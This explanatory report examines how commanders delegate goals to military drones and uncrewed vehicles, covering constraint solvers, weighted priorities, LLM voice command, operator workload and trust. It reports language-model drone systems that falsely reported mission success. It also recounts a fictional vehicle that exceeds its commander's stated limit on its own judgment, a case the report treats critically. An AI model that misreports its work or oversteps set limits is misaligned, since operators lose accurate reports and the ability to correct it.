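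Doherty and colleagues illustrate this with the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, where four aircraft would have to watch a reactor from four sides at once. If aircraft 1 to 4 start watching at times *s*₁ to *s*₄ and stop at *e*₁ to *e*₄, the central requirement is:

*s*₁ = *s*₂ = *s*₃ = *s*₄

*e*₁ = *e*₂ = *e*₃ = *e*₄

*e*₁ − *s*₁ ≥ minimum duration

Other constraints require surveillance equipment and radiation protection. Software looks for any four aircraft that fit, so the operator does not have to name specific ones.

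Software can translate many such formulas into a problem for a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying every condition at once. Suppose the operator wants an aircraft to watch for 20 minutes, but it has fuel for 40 minutes and must fly 12 minutes each way. It can watch for at most 40 − 24 = 16 minutes. The solver finds the conflict, and the operator can choose another aircraft or a shorter watch before takeoff.

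The verification covers only the formulas, not the weather or the commander's wishes. An unusually strong headwind could make the flight longer than the stated maximum. If an operator entered the wrong reactor, the solver would still confirm that four aircraft can watch it for 20 minutes.

Fighter pilots have no time to write instructions in logic, so Dudek and Schulte, in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, propose a simpler form for a pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft while flying a crewed one. A task consists of an action, a target, success criteria and constraints. The pilot must always give the action and the target, but constraints are optional, and the software can infer some of the success criteria from the action.

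Dudek and Schulte, of the German armed forces' university in Munich, rely more on feedback than on proof. When the pilot creates a task, the software checks whether it is plausible and offers alternatives if it is not. When the pilot assigns the task, the software can flag conflicts with other tasks or with the mission's objectives. Before the aircraft starts, it can display its next actions, and during the flight it can warn the pilot if it no longer predicts success. Afterwards, it reports the outcome and the resources used.

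A solver is better at finding impossible orders, while a display of upcoming actions is better at revealing an order that the aircraft could carry out but the pilot did not mean. The display helps only if the pilot reads it, and pilots in combat have little time to read. Dudek and Schulte had built voice and touch controls for assigning tasks but had not yet studied how different kinds of feedback affect performance.

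### Priorities as numbers

Miller's fifth method, policy, is meant for when a commander has to give instructions well before anyone can tell what situation they will apply to. The commander states how much various outcomes are worth, rather than naming a result or an action, and software uses those values when it has to choose.

Miller and his colleagues built such a system to share out scarce bandwidth on a battlefield radio network. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise this to 0.8 when a reconnaissance task needs the information from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software applies the most specific rule that fits. Senior commanders have their own policies, and each can decide how to combine them with a subordinate's, for example by setting a ceiling or taking an average. If a captain gives a request 0.9 and the colonel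 gives it 0.5, the network uses 0.5 under a ceiling or 0.7 under a simple average, instead of the value the captain chose.

The same method could govern the patrol over the strait, which ran short of fuel because it chased a fast boat. The software could score each option from 0 to 1 on two outcomes, intercepting the boat and covering the strait.

| Option | Interception | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
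| Chase the contact | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stay on patrol | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The commander sets a weight *w* for interception, and coverage gets the remainder, 1 − *w*. The totals are:

chase = 0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

stay = 0.3*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.6*w*

Staying and chasing both score 0.66 when the weight *w* is 0.4. Staying scores higher when *w* is 0.35, at 0.69 to 0.64, and chasing scores higher when *w* is 0.45, at 0.68 to 0.63.

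A commander who puts a weight of 0.45 on interception and 0.55 on coverage has told the aircraft that coverage matters more, and could easily fail to foresee that they will leave the strait anyway. They leave because chasing raises the interception score by 0.6 and lowers the coverage score by only 0.4. The aircraft will chase whenever the weight on interception is above 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, and that threshold depends entirely on the scores. The commander sets the weights, but the scores come from formulas that engineers wrote and from whatever the aircraft detect at the time.

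The scores also change from night to night. If the relief aircraft are late, a chase does more damage to coverage, and its coverage score might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The choice now flips at a weight of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5, so with the weight still at 0.45, aircraft that chased a boat on Monday stay on patrol on Tuesday. This looks erratic to the commander, although the software applied the same rule both nights. Real missions have more than two outcomes, which makes the tipping points even harder to work out in one's head.

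Before take-off, designers could show the commander what the aircraft would do in a dozen typical situations with the chosen weights. The commander would then approve decisions as well as numbers, and officers are used to judging decisions rather than numbers. Weights are the wrong tool for anything a commander would never trade away. If at least one aircraft must always remain over the strait, this should be a firm constraint, because a weight makes leaving less attractive without forbidding it. With the scores in the table, even a weight of 0.55 on coverage did not keep the aircraft there.

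### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence commanders already use three two-word statuses to delegate the authority to fire. Under *weapons hold*, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at any target they have not identified as friendly. A commander can change the status with a brief radio message and can set different statuses for, say, helicopters and jets. The law of war and the rules of engagement apply under every status, so *weapons free* does not permit a crew to shoot down an aircraft it knows to be an airliner.

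*Tight* and *free* differ in how crews treat an aircraft they cannot identify. Under *tight* they leave it alone, so an enemy bomber may get through. Under *free* they may shoot it down, but it may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The commander chooses between these risks based on how many friendly aircraft are in the area and how dangerous an attack would be.

A machine can easily apply a weapons control status such as *tight* or *free* once somebody has defined "identified". Suppose its software estimates a 70 percent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile and a 10 percent chance that it is friendly, and engineers have set the threshold for either identification at 95 percent. The aircraft is then unidentified, so the machine holds fire under *tight* but may attack under *free*. If the engineers had set the threshold for "hostile" at 65 percent, the machine could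 attack under *tight* too. A commander who orders *weapons tight* without knowing the threshold is leaving the engineers to decide how certain the machine must be before it attacks.

The statuses work because they cover only one decision, when a unit may fire, and the crews using them have trained together for years. The commander's intent separately explains why the unit is there.

### Can a machine follow intent?

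Hepworth and colleagues think the principles of mission command can largely apply to machines. They revisited R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles do, published by the Association of the United States Army, and gave more favorable answers on the four that Bunker had doubted.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Does not apply | Does not apply |
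| Risk acceptance | Applies | Applies |
| Mission orders | Applies in part | Applies |
| Commander's intent | Applies in part | Applies |
| Disciplined initiative | Applies in part | Applies, within functional bounds |
| Shared understanding | Applies in part | Applies, as functional confidence |

They attribute the revisions to recent advances in AI and to their literature review, but the revisions also depend heavily on what "functional" means. They accept that a machine cannot trust its commander or understand a mission as a person does. In their view, it can hold a functional model of the mission, including its objectives, constraints and the commander's intent, and this is enough for shared understanding. A commander can likewise have confidence in a machine that cannot return it.

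The argument starts from a fictional case in which a soldier is badly wounded, enemy missiles keep helicopters away, and a commander entrusts the casualty to a driverless ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly concealed one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints back, as a soldier would. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey time. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. It tries to report this, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the report arrives.

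Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, since the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the larger purpose. The case is well chosen because the commander asked for a recommendation but did not say whether the vehicle should wait for an answer. Waiting might have killed the soldier, so driving on looks obviously right. If the tree had been bait for an ambush, the same decision would have looked like disobedience. Because the vehicle is fictional, the story shows what following intent would look like but is not evidence that any machine can do it.

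A lieutenant understands more than the objectives listed in an order. In the earlier bridge example, a machine whose model includes the aim of crossing the river could look for a ford once the enemy had destroyed the bridge. If it then received a report that the enemy reserves had turned back, a lieutenant in its place would realise that speed no longer mattered and that a dangerous night crossing was no longer worth the risk. The machine would reach that conclusion only if its model linked the need for speed to the reserves. A functional model may therefore match human behaviour in every tested case and still differ from it in a new one.

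Hepworth and colleagues give an example of soldiers misreading a machine's behaviour. A supply vehicle keeps close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, gives extra weight to familiar data. The soldiers conclude that it has grown attached to him. Soldiers who saw a vehicle take a sensible detour could be equally wrong about the reason.

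One reasonable reply to this objection is that armies cannot inspect a lieutenant's understanding either, and judge it from behaviour in exercises. If a machine behaved well across enough varied and difficult tests, a commander might not care whether it understood. But success in an exercise is better evidence about a lieutenant than about a machine, because a lieutenant shares the commander's background knowledge and is likely to handle new situations in familiar ways. Researchers also lack a way to measure a machine's understanding. Hepworth and colleagues observe that studies of shared understanding measure only how well people understand the machine, and that nobody has properly defined the machine's side. Their favourable verdict on shared understanding is therefore best read as a design aim.

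They use the assessment to argue for a change of standard. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on *meaningful human control*, the proposed standard that people keep enough understanding and influence over a weapon to be responsible for its effects. Hepworth and colleagues read this as requiring a person who oversees the machine directly and can step in. They object that an enemy can jam or attack the radio links that such oversight needs, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want from automation. They propose *meaningful human command* instead. A commander would state the intent and the limits, the machine would act freely within a range of behaviour that the military had tested and certified beforehand, and the unit's ordinary procedures would keep people accountable. (Devitt had used the phrase in 2023 for a different scheme, based on directives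 that a commander approves in advance.)

The point about jamming is persuasive, because a right to intervene is of little use without a working radio. But the proposal moves most of the safeguards to before the mission. If the intent is ambiguous or the certification tests missed something, nobody may be able to correct the machine once it has left. The commander's words therefore have to be clearer under meaningful human command than under meaningful human control, and they have to be translated more reliably into instructions for the machine.

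### Orders in ordinary language

The commander in the evacuation story talks to the vehicle, but most real systems have required much more of their operators. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) criticises earlier software for groups of drones for assuming that an operator could specify goals, constraints and costs precisely in machine-readable form. Other systems accepted speech or text, but only a fixed set of commands, such as "take off" or "scan area". Large language models, AI programs trained on huge amounts of text, can turn an ordinary sentence into waypoints or flight-control code.

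In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million contest for software that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), at least two of the successful bids included an open-source model from OpenAI. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting. In *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge*, TechRadar doubted whether speaking would be any faster than other ways of giving orders, and noted that military swarms remained largely unproven in combat. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that in November the Pentagon announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle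 Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles.

Restricting a model to translation is a sensible precaution, but translation still involves choices. If a commander says "keep an eye on the bridge", someone or something has to decide which bridge, from how far away and for how long. A model that fills in those details influences what the drones do, even if it doesn't control them directly.

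*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in letting language models direct drones. The same instructions can produce different behaviour on different occasions, which makes testing difficult. Models on their own also tend to lose track during long tasks, and mistakes in the behaviour they generate can cause collisions. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) adds that models running on remote servers respond too slowly to supervise a swarm, and that any model may produce content with no basis in the order.

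Its remedy is to give the language model as little to do as possible. A small model on a local computer turns the transcribed speech into a structured form. Conventional planning programs, which always give the same result for the same input, then assign the tasks and control their execution. This keeps the model's unpredictable output away from the flight controls, but the model can still fill in the form incorrectly. If the form names the wrong bridge, the planning programs will send the drones to watch it, so the operator still needs to check the completed form before the drones leave.

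*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports such errors in a system that turned one sentence from an operator into search routes for up to five drones. Eleven missions failed. In five, the model placed no waypoint near the incident the drones were meant to find, so none flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software failed to report it. An operator might catch such errors when the system displays the planned waypoints before launch or when it returns images afterwards. But the display is of limited help if the operator does not know where the incident is, and even a successful mission can return dozens of images to inspect. The researchers ran each configuration only once and used fixed sentences, so the results give little evidence of how the system would handle a real commander's varied phrasing.

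False reports of success may be worse than reported failures, because they give the commander no reason to look again. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) examined 123 failures in tests of language models commanding drones. In 62 of them, the operator received a report that the mission had succeeded. The researchers' own server had composed 30 of those reports, and the models merely repeated them. In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the movement tool returned "success" when the drone had accepted an order to fly somewhere, and the model went on to the next step as though the drone had arrived. All 20 ended with a false report of success.

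The model made false reports mostly when it received no sign of the error. In 18 trials where the error was plainly visible to it, it made none. The researchers concluded that whichever component holds the actual state of the mission should also report on it. In a drone group, the software that measures a drone's position would report "arrived", not the language model that sent the drone there.

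## Does delegation reduce the operator's workload?

Calling a play seems to leave an operator with less to do than entering forty waypoints, but somebody still has to prepare the order, check the plan, watch the result and deal with failures. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity, so the same mission can be easy for a rested crew and too much for a tired one. Delegation reduces workload very little if the operator must approve every turn the aircraft makes, and Miller expects the reduction to grow as the supervisor hands over more authority.

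### How researchers measure workload

The easiest way to measure workload is to have operators fill in a questionnaire after a mission, rating such things as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. But this compresses the whole mission into one number. Suppose an operator's load is 10 out of 100 for 58 minutes, then 100 for two minutes while three aircraft go astray. The average is only 13, as it might be for an easy hour, even though an aircraft may have been lost in those two minutes. Some soldiers also dislike admitting that they struggled.

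Researchers can instead add a secondary task, such as answering text messages, and time the answers. A slow answer suggests that the main task left the operator little spare capacity, but it may also mean that the operator sensibly ignored the message at first. The secondary task also adds to the workload it is supposed to measure.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity, can track an operator's workload from moment to moment without interrupting the operator. But they also respond to things other than workload, since fear raises the heart rate and dim light widens the pupils. They can also detect a change in workload that has little effect on the mission. In a simulated reconnaissance and strike experiment with 30 volunteers, pupil measurements suggested that workload was lower with a control station that adapted to the operator's gaze, but the mission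 success rate rose only from 88.4 to 90.4 percent.

Software can also log busy time, the share of a mission that an operator spends clicking, typing or carrying out other recorded tasks. This measure leaves out thinking, so an operator who stares at the screen, unable to work out what an aircraft is doing, counts as idle.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Crandall and Cummings (2007) looked for ways to measure teams in which one person controls several robots. At the time, most working teams still needed several people to control a single robot. A common estimate of how many robots one person can handle is *fan-out*, which is calculated from neglect time (how long a robot can work acceptably without attention) and interaction time (how long the operator then needs to set it going again).

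fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a vehicle can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can attend to 120 ÷ 30 = 4 other vehicles and return just as it needs help. The operator can therefore supervise five vehicles in total.

This estimate leaves out the time a vehicle waits while the operator switches screens and works out what it has been doing. If that adds 30 seconds, each visit takes 60 seconds, and the estimate drops to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. Even without any waiting, five vehicles fill the operator's whole 150-second cycle, leaving no time to answer a radio call, and if one visit overruns, every later one is late.

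In combat, several of the formula's assumptions fail together. It assumes that requests for attention are evenly spaced, but jamming can disrupt all five aircraft at once. The last one then waits 4 × 30 = 120 seconds before the operator looks at it. The formula also assumes that neglect time is fixed, but an enemy who moves, hides and shoots will shorten it. If neglect time halves to 60 seconds and each visit still takes 60, one person can supervise only two vehicles. A fighter pilot or a soldier under fire also has other duties, which the formula leaves out.

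The formula also assumes that the vehicles work independently. ASSURE (2021), an American research project on supervising several drones in civil airspace, ran separate experiments on loosely coupled and tightly coupled tasks. In a tightly coupled task, such as one where two aircraft must reach a target together, a delay to one disrupts the other, and the operator has to deal with both.

Fan-out also shows why delegating a larger goal may not let an operator handle more vehicles. An aircraft with a larger goal might manage alone for 10 minutes instead of two. But if the operator now needs 150 seconds instead of 30 to brief it and check its plan, fan-out is still 600 ÷ 150 + 1 = 5. It rises only if neglect time grows by a larger proportion than interaction time.

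All this describes an operator who handles vehicles one at a time. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, by Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, distinguishes this sequential style from a playbook style, in which the operator can direct several robots with one plan. When one order covers a group, the number of visits the operator must make no longer rises with the number of vehicles, at least until some vehicles need individual help.

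### Competence, workload and unpredictability

Fan-out counts vehicles regardless of whether the commander would approve of what they do. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, describe a trade-off between the competence of the whole system, the operator's workload and the unpredictability of the result. Competence is the range of situations the person and the machine can handle together. Each situation requires decisions, and making them, before or during the mission, adds to the operator's workload, while leaving them to the software means the operator cannot be sure what it will do. A system that does very little, such as an aircraft that circles its last waypoint whatever happens below, can keep both workload and unpredictability low.

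If the weather, the fuel supply, the target's movements and the radio link can each be in one of three states, there are 81 possible combinations. An operator who spent two minutes on instructions for each would need 162 minutes, and the aircraft would still have no instructions for anything else. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes instructing at this extreme as turning into programming. Calling a play is the opposite extreme. Reviewing the software's plan before launch is in between. It takes longer than calling a play but gives the operator a better idea of what to expect.

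Human subordinates ease this trade-off because they bring unspoken knowledge. In Miller's example, an American football captain who calls for a long pass does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. A machine's default behaviours, such as returning home after a lost link, supply a little of this knowledge. They shorten the instructions, but they surprise an operator who has forgotten them or has not thought about how they will interact with an order.

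More explanation from the machine would reduce the surprises, but the operator would have to spend time absorbing it. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people any mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. Supervisors therefore have to choose which of these details to go without.

### Capture the flag with eight robots

The best-known experiments on plays used RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes three of them. Participants used plays, waypoints or both to supervise up to eight robots against a team of equal size.

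In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, and participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control. But they reported slightly higher workload than with less flexible controls, probably because they also had to decide when to delegate.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. According to Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, they differed in the size of the order and in how many robots received it. From smallest to largest, the orders were a waypoint, a play, such as patrolling a border, and a "superplay", such as a general offence that combined several plays. Depending on the interface, participants gave each order to one robot, to the whole team or to any group they chose.

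| | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better with flexible interfaces | No benefit from flexible interfaces |
| Reported workload | Lower | Significantly higher |

Participants also reported more workload when they had only waypoints than when they had plays, so steering was more work than delegating. But choosing freely between the two may have become a burden once there were eight robots. In a U.S. Army simulation, participants likewise reported higher workload with eight robots than with four, and they detected significantly fewer targets. People with better control of their attention reported lower workload, so the right number of vehicles depends partly on who is supervising them.

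Furukawa used a computer model of an operator to test the idea that flexibility had become a burden, running it 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The modelled workload was high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, much as the participants had reported. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Furukawa had assumed that an operator would need to step in about twice as often with eight robots as with four, and that more options would slow decisions. These assumptions partly produced both effects. The model also underestimated workload for the two interfaces for commanding the whole team at once, until Furukawa changed the assumed rate of intervention.

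The game was simple, and the experiments are more than twenty years old. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) cautioned that little research existed on how people supervise uncrewed vehicles. RoboFlag's plays were fixed routines, whereas newer software can do much more of the planning itself. The comparison of interfaces is more likely to still apply than any particular limit on the number of robots.

### Letting operators change a planner's priorities

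Workload measures can disagree even within one experiment. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues examined whether operators benefit from adjusting a planning program's priorities during a mission. Their 30 participants had an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, in a search for ten hidden targets. The software planned routes and divided tasks among the vehicles. The participants identified targets, approved attacks, and accepted or changed the software's plans.

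Ten participants worked with priorities the designers had fixed. Another ten could choose one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more ground or saving fuel. The last ten could choose any combination. Everyone did two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one with new rules every five minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in busy time or in their own ratings of how busy they had been. On the secondary tasks in the mission with changing rules, however, participants who could tick several priorities answered two timed questions faster than those with fixed priorities. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign of spare mental capacity. The evidence is modest, because the other two timed responses in that mission showed no significant difference, and neither did any in the mission with constant rules.

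Overall mission performance did not differ significantly either, although the people who could select several priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. Those limited to one priority at a time had to switch more often, changing the settings an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for those who could combine priorities. The single-priority group also included the only three participants who destroyed a target when the rules forbade it. Three people are too few to prove that the controls caused these violations, but neither busy time nor the participants' ratings had indicated a problem with this interface.

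Working around the planner took some effort. One participant with the most flexible controls complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." For that participant, the work of managing the planner had replaced the work of directing vehicles.

### From a dozen vehicles to a hundred

IMPACT, a later research system from the U.S. Air Force, gives an operator more help after a play begins. To watch a building from the air, for example, an operator calls a play, and a software agent recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel use (*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, 2022). Other software plans the route. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that the approach helped operators effectively manage a dozen simulated air, ground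 and sea vehicles defending a base.

Under the fan-out formula, a person who gives each of twelve vehicles 30 seconds of attention in turn can manage them all only if each vehicle can operate alone for 11 × 30 = 330 seconds. IMPACT suggests that good planning software can let one person manage that many vehicles effectively in a simulator. However, this finding concerns how well the mission is managed, and an operator can manage a mission well while working very hard.

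For a hundred vehicles, the same calculation gives 99 × 30 = 2,970 seconds, so each vehicle would have to operate alone for almost 50 minutes. Few vehicles could do that in a fight, so the operator of a large swarm has to command vehicles in groups. DARPA's OFFSET programme developed swarms of small air and ground robots for fighting in cities. At its final field exercise, in 2021, one commander directed about a hundred robots on an Army training site. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.

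The exercise is stronger evidence than a simulation because real robots break down and lose their radio links. But it involved only one operator, who came from the team that had developed the system, and an infantry officer with a week's training might do much worse. The operator's frequent overload also suggests that a hundred robots left little capacity to handle another problem.

In a 2026 report, the U.S. Army's aeromedical research laboratory, USAARL, compared automation that pilots switch on voluntarily with automation that activates whether they want it or not, and displays that explain what the automation is doing with displays that do not. The study covered workload, trust and pilots' awareness of the situation. Such automation is hard to design because software that takes over a task from an overloaded pilot also gives that pilot something new to understand. Earlier experiments,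 with 120 participants in total, found that workload stays raised for a while after a task passes between manual and automatic control.

In 2026 tests of language models, operators received false reports of success in about half of the failed missions described earlier, so they also have to check the drones themselves. This uses up some of the time they saved by speaking an order instead of programming it.

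### How the work changes form

The National Academies' *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) predicted that operators would act at different times as monitors, controllers and supervisors, and that each role would place new demands on them. Switching between roles is part of the difficulty, because a supervisor who has spent an hour glancing at a map may have to take direct control of a vehicle within seconds.

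Automation most often replaces manual work with monitoring, which people are consistently poor at. When the automation works well, there is little to notice, so attention wanders. Questionnaires may correctly record low workload during such a shift, but having too little to do is also a problem, because bored operators react slowly when something does happen.

Failures then return work to the operator in bursts. Suppose five aircraft each need two minutes of help in an hour. If the requests are spread out, the operator has ten minutes of light work. If a storm or a jammer triggers all five requests at once, the last aircraft waits eight minutes for help. The average workload is the same in both cases, but only in the second could the operator lose an aircraft while it waits.

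Loss of skill makes the bursts worse. Clare and colleagues warn that operators who cannot tell how an automated planner reached its solution may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and that this can degrade their skills. A person who has not planned a route by hand for a year will be slow to do so when the planner fails. Units can prevent this with regular practice, but the practice takes up some of the time saved. *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) lists higher training requirements and higher workload among the possible drawbacks of automation.

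Operators may also use spare capacity to take on more. In a delegation experiment designed with future Army helicopters in mind, participants delegated more tasks to automation as it became more capable. The number of messages they sent it stayed the same, apparently because they bundled tasks together, and their reported workload did not change.

### When does delegation save work?

A rough test is to compare the time needed to do a job by hand with:

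briefing time + monitoring time + (chance of failure × repair time)

Suppose a search takes 30 minutes of manual control. Delegating it takes eight minutes of briefing and six of monitoring, and a failure would take another 40 minutes to sort out. With a 10 percent chance of failure, the expected time is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 minutes, so delegation saves 12. With a 40 percent chance, it is 8 + 6 + 16 = 30 minutes, the same as manual control. These are averages, and an operator whose search fails spends 54 minutes on it. A unit that cannot spare that much time during a battle may be better off with manual control, even when delegation saves time on average.

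Delegation therefore suits frequent, well-defined jobs that software does reliably and that operators can check quickly. In another Army simulation, participants used robots to try to surround moving targets. They succeeded 63 percent of the time by hand and 89 percent with help from a coordinating program. Coordinating the robots is largely geometry, which software does faster than people, and operators can see on a map whether the target has escaped.

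Authority can differ from one function to the next, so a supervisor can also save attention for the steps where a mistake would matter most. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of photographing a target, where the software might have full authority over the flight but only recommend how to take the photograph. If every step needs approval, the operator still has to think through the whole mission and also has to understand the software's plan for it.

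Some of the apparent savings are work that has moved to an earlier stage. If specialists spend ten hours writing and testing a play that saves an operator 12 minutes per mission, it takes 50 missions to save as much time as they spent. An army may accept this even for a play that it uses less often, because operators' time under fire matters more than specialists' time in an office. For an unusual mission that nobody will repeat, the same preparation is probably a waste.

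Other work moves to people whom a study of the operator's workload leaves out. If each aircraft sends two images a minute and an analyst needs 20 seconds to examine one, each aircraft takes up 40 seconds of an analyst's time every minute. Four aircraft produce 160 seconds of work per minute and so need three analysts, whom a headquarters leaves out when it reports "one operator, four aircraft."

Sharing the work among operators can still be worthwhile. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators supervising robots together and found that specialisation correlated with performance. Their experiment also suggested that spare capacity may emerge when operators coordinate. To use that capacity, a unit has to decide in advance who will take over a struggling operator's aircraft.

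## When do people trust a machine with a goal, and when should they?

Delegating saves an operator's attention only if they leave the machine alone for a while. How long they leave it depends partly on how much they trust it. Operators miss failures that need a person to step in when they trust the machine too much, and go back to steering it when they trust it too little.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

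In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as switching the software on and looking elsewhere. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes intentions, but intentions become actions only if circumstances allow. Researchers who only watch behaviour can therefore misjudge trust. A pilot may trust an autopilot but lack the time to engage it, and an overloaded operator may leave an aircraft to its software without trusting it.

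*Over-trust* is trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Lee and See mention pilots who left the autopilot in control of an Airbus A320 even as it crashed. *Under-trust* is trust that falls short of what the machine can do, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Trust is calibrated when it leads people to rely on a machine as much as its reliability in the situation justifies.

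Operators need to judge each of a machine's functions separately and adjust their trust as conditions change. If the software on the reconnaissance aircraft plans routes well but mistakes tractors for trucks at dusk, a well-calibrated operator accepts the routes but checks the images, more carefully as the light fades. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that differs between a machine's functions, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in the machine's ability from moment to moment.

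A trusting temperament is not necessarily a problem. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say this needs more research.

They also distinguish three grounds for trust: a machine's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

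### Delegation as a contract

Miller argued in 2014 that delegating a task creates a kind of contract, in which the supervisor in effect tells the subordinate, "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you". The instruction makes the supervisor's intent explicit, so both sides can judge the result against it. It also sets expectations, so the subordinate has less to report. For example, a senior anaesthetist supervising several operations reviews each plan at the start and hears occasional updates. Colleagues interrupt only for significant departures from the plan.

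The contract also helps assign blame. If the work goes wrong, the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate received the instruction, understood it as the supervisor did and could carry it out. A subordinate who followed a bad instruction has not broken the contract, because in Miller's view detecting the mistake was not the subordinate's job. This reasoning fits armies imperfectly, since a soldier who obeys an illegal order may still be to blame.

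Much of the contract is unstated. Miller calls the shared rules and priorities behind an instruction its "backplane", and thinks machines should use them to question orders. If a play would reduce an aircraft's fuel to the minimum, the software should warn the pilot before it starts. A commander might knowingly send an aircraft on a one-way mission, but should have to confirm the order.

A machine cannot be a party to such a contract, because a party must have something to lose by breaking the terms, and a machine has nothing to lose. It can do something like accepting terms. The Linköping aircraft, for instance, reject a task if their software calculates that they lack the fuel or equipment. But the promise not to blame matters to a lieutenant, who has a career and a conscience. The possibility of blame also encourages the lieutenant to think about cases that the order left out, whereas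 an aircraft handles those cases only as well as its engineers prepared it to.

It makes more sense to treat the contract as one between the commander and the people who built, tested and certified the machine. They promise that it will behave in a certain way within stated limits, and the commander promises to use it within those limits. The weakness is that the engineers are absent when the commander gives the order and may know nothing about the mission. Unlike a lieutenant, who can object on the spot, they can object only through whatever warnings the software contains.

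Miller also thought that human supervisors had one reason to trust machines more than people, which was that machines, "to date at least", never tried to mislead them about following instructions. That reason is less convincing now, because the false reports of success in the language-model drone tests misled the operator, even though most of them needed no intention to deceive. Operators therefore need to calibrate their trust in a machine's reports separately from their trust in its flying.

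### Measuring trust in a dogfight

According to DARPA's *ACE*, the Air Combat Evolution programme set out to teach software to dogfight and to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in it. But if pilots already trust the software too much, increasing their trust makes it less well calibrated.

In the first phase, the contractor SoarTech modelled trust from pilots' interactions with the system and from physiological data. The next step, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human–AI Trust*, was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting software could do.

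Researchers at the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace, both of which had supported SoarTech's work, published an experiment of the same kind. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) describe nine evaluation pilots who flew nine scenarios in a real aircraft. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and did a separate mission-management task. The researchers inferred trust from three things:

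- whether the pilot disengaged the agent;
- how often the pilot looked across to check on it;
- the pilot's mental workload, measured in real time.

Highland and colleagues checked these indicators against conventional subjective measures of trust. Each indicator is ambiguous on its own. A pilot who disengages the agent may distrust it or may have correctly spotted a fault, and one who rarely checks it may be confident in it or absorbed in the other task. They left for later work the question of whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. Answering it also requires measuring how well the software was performing at the same moments.

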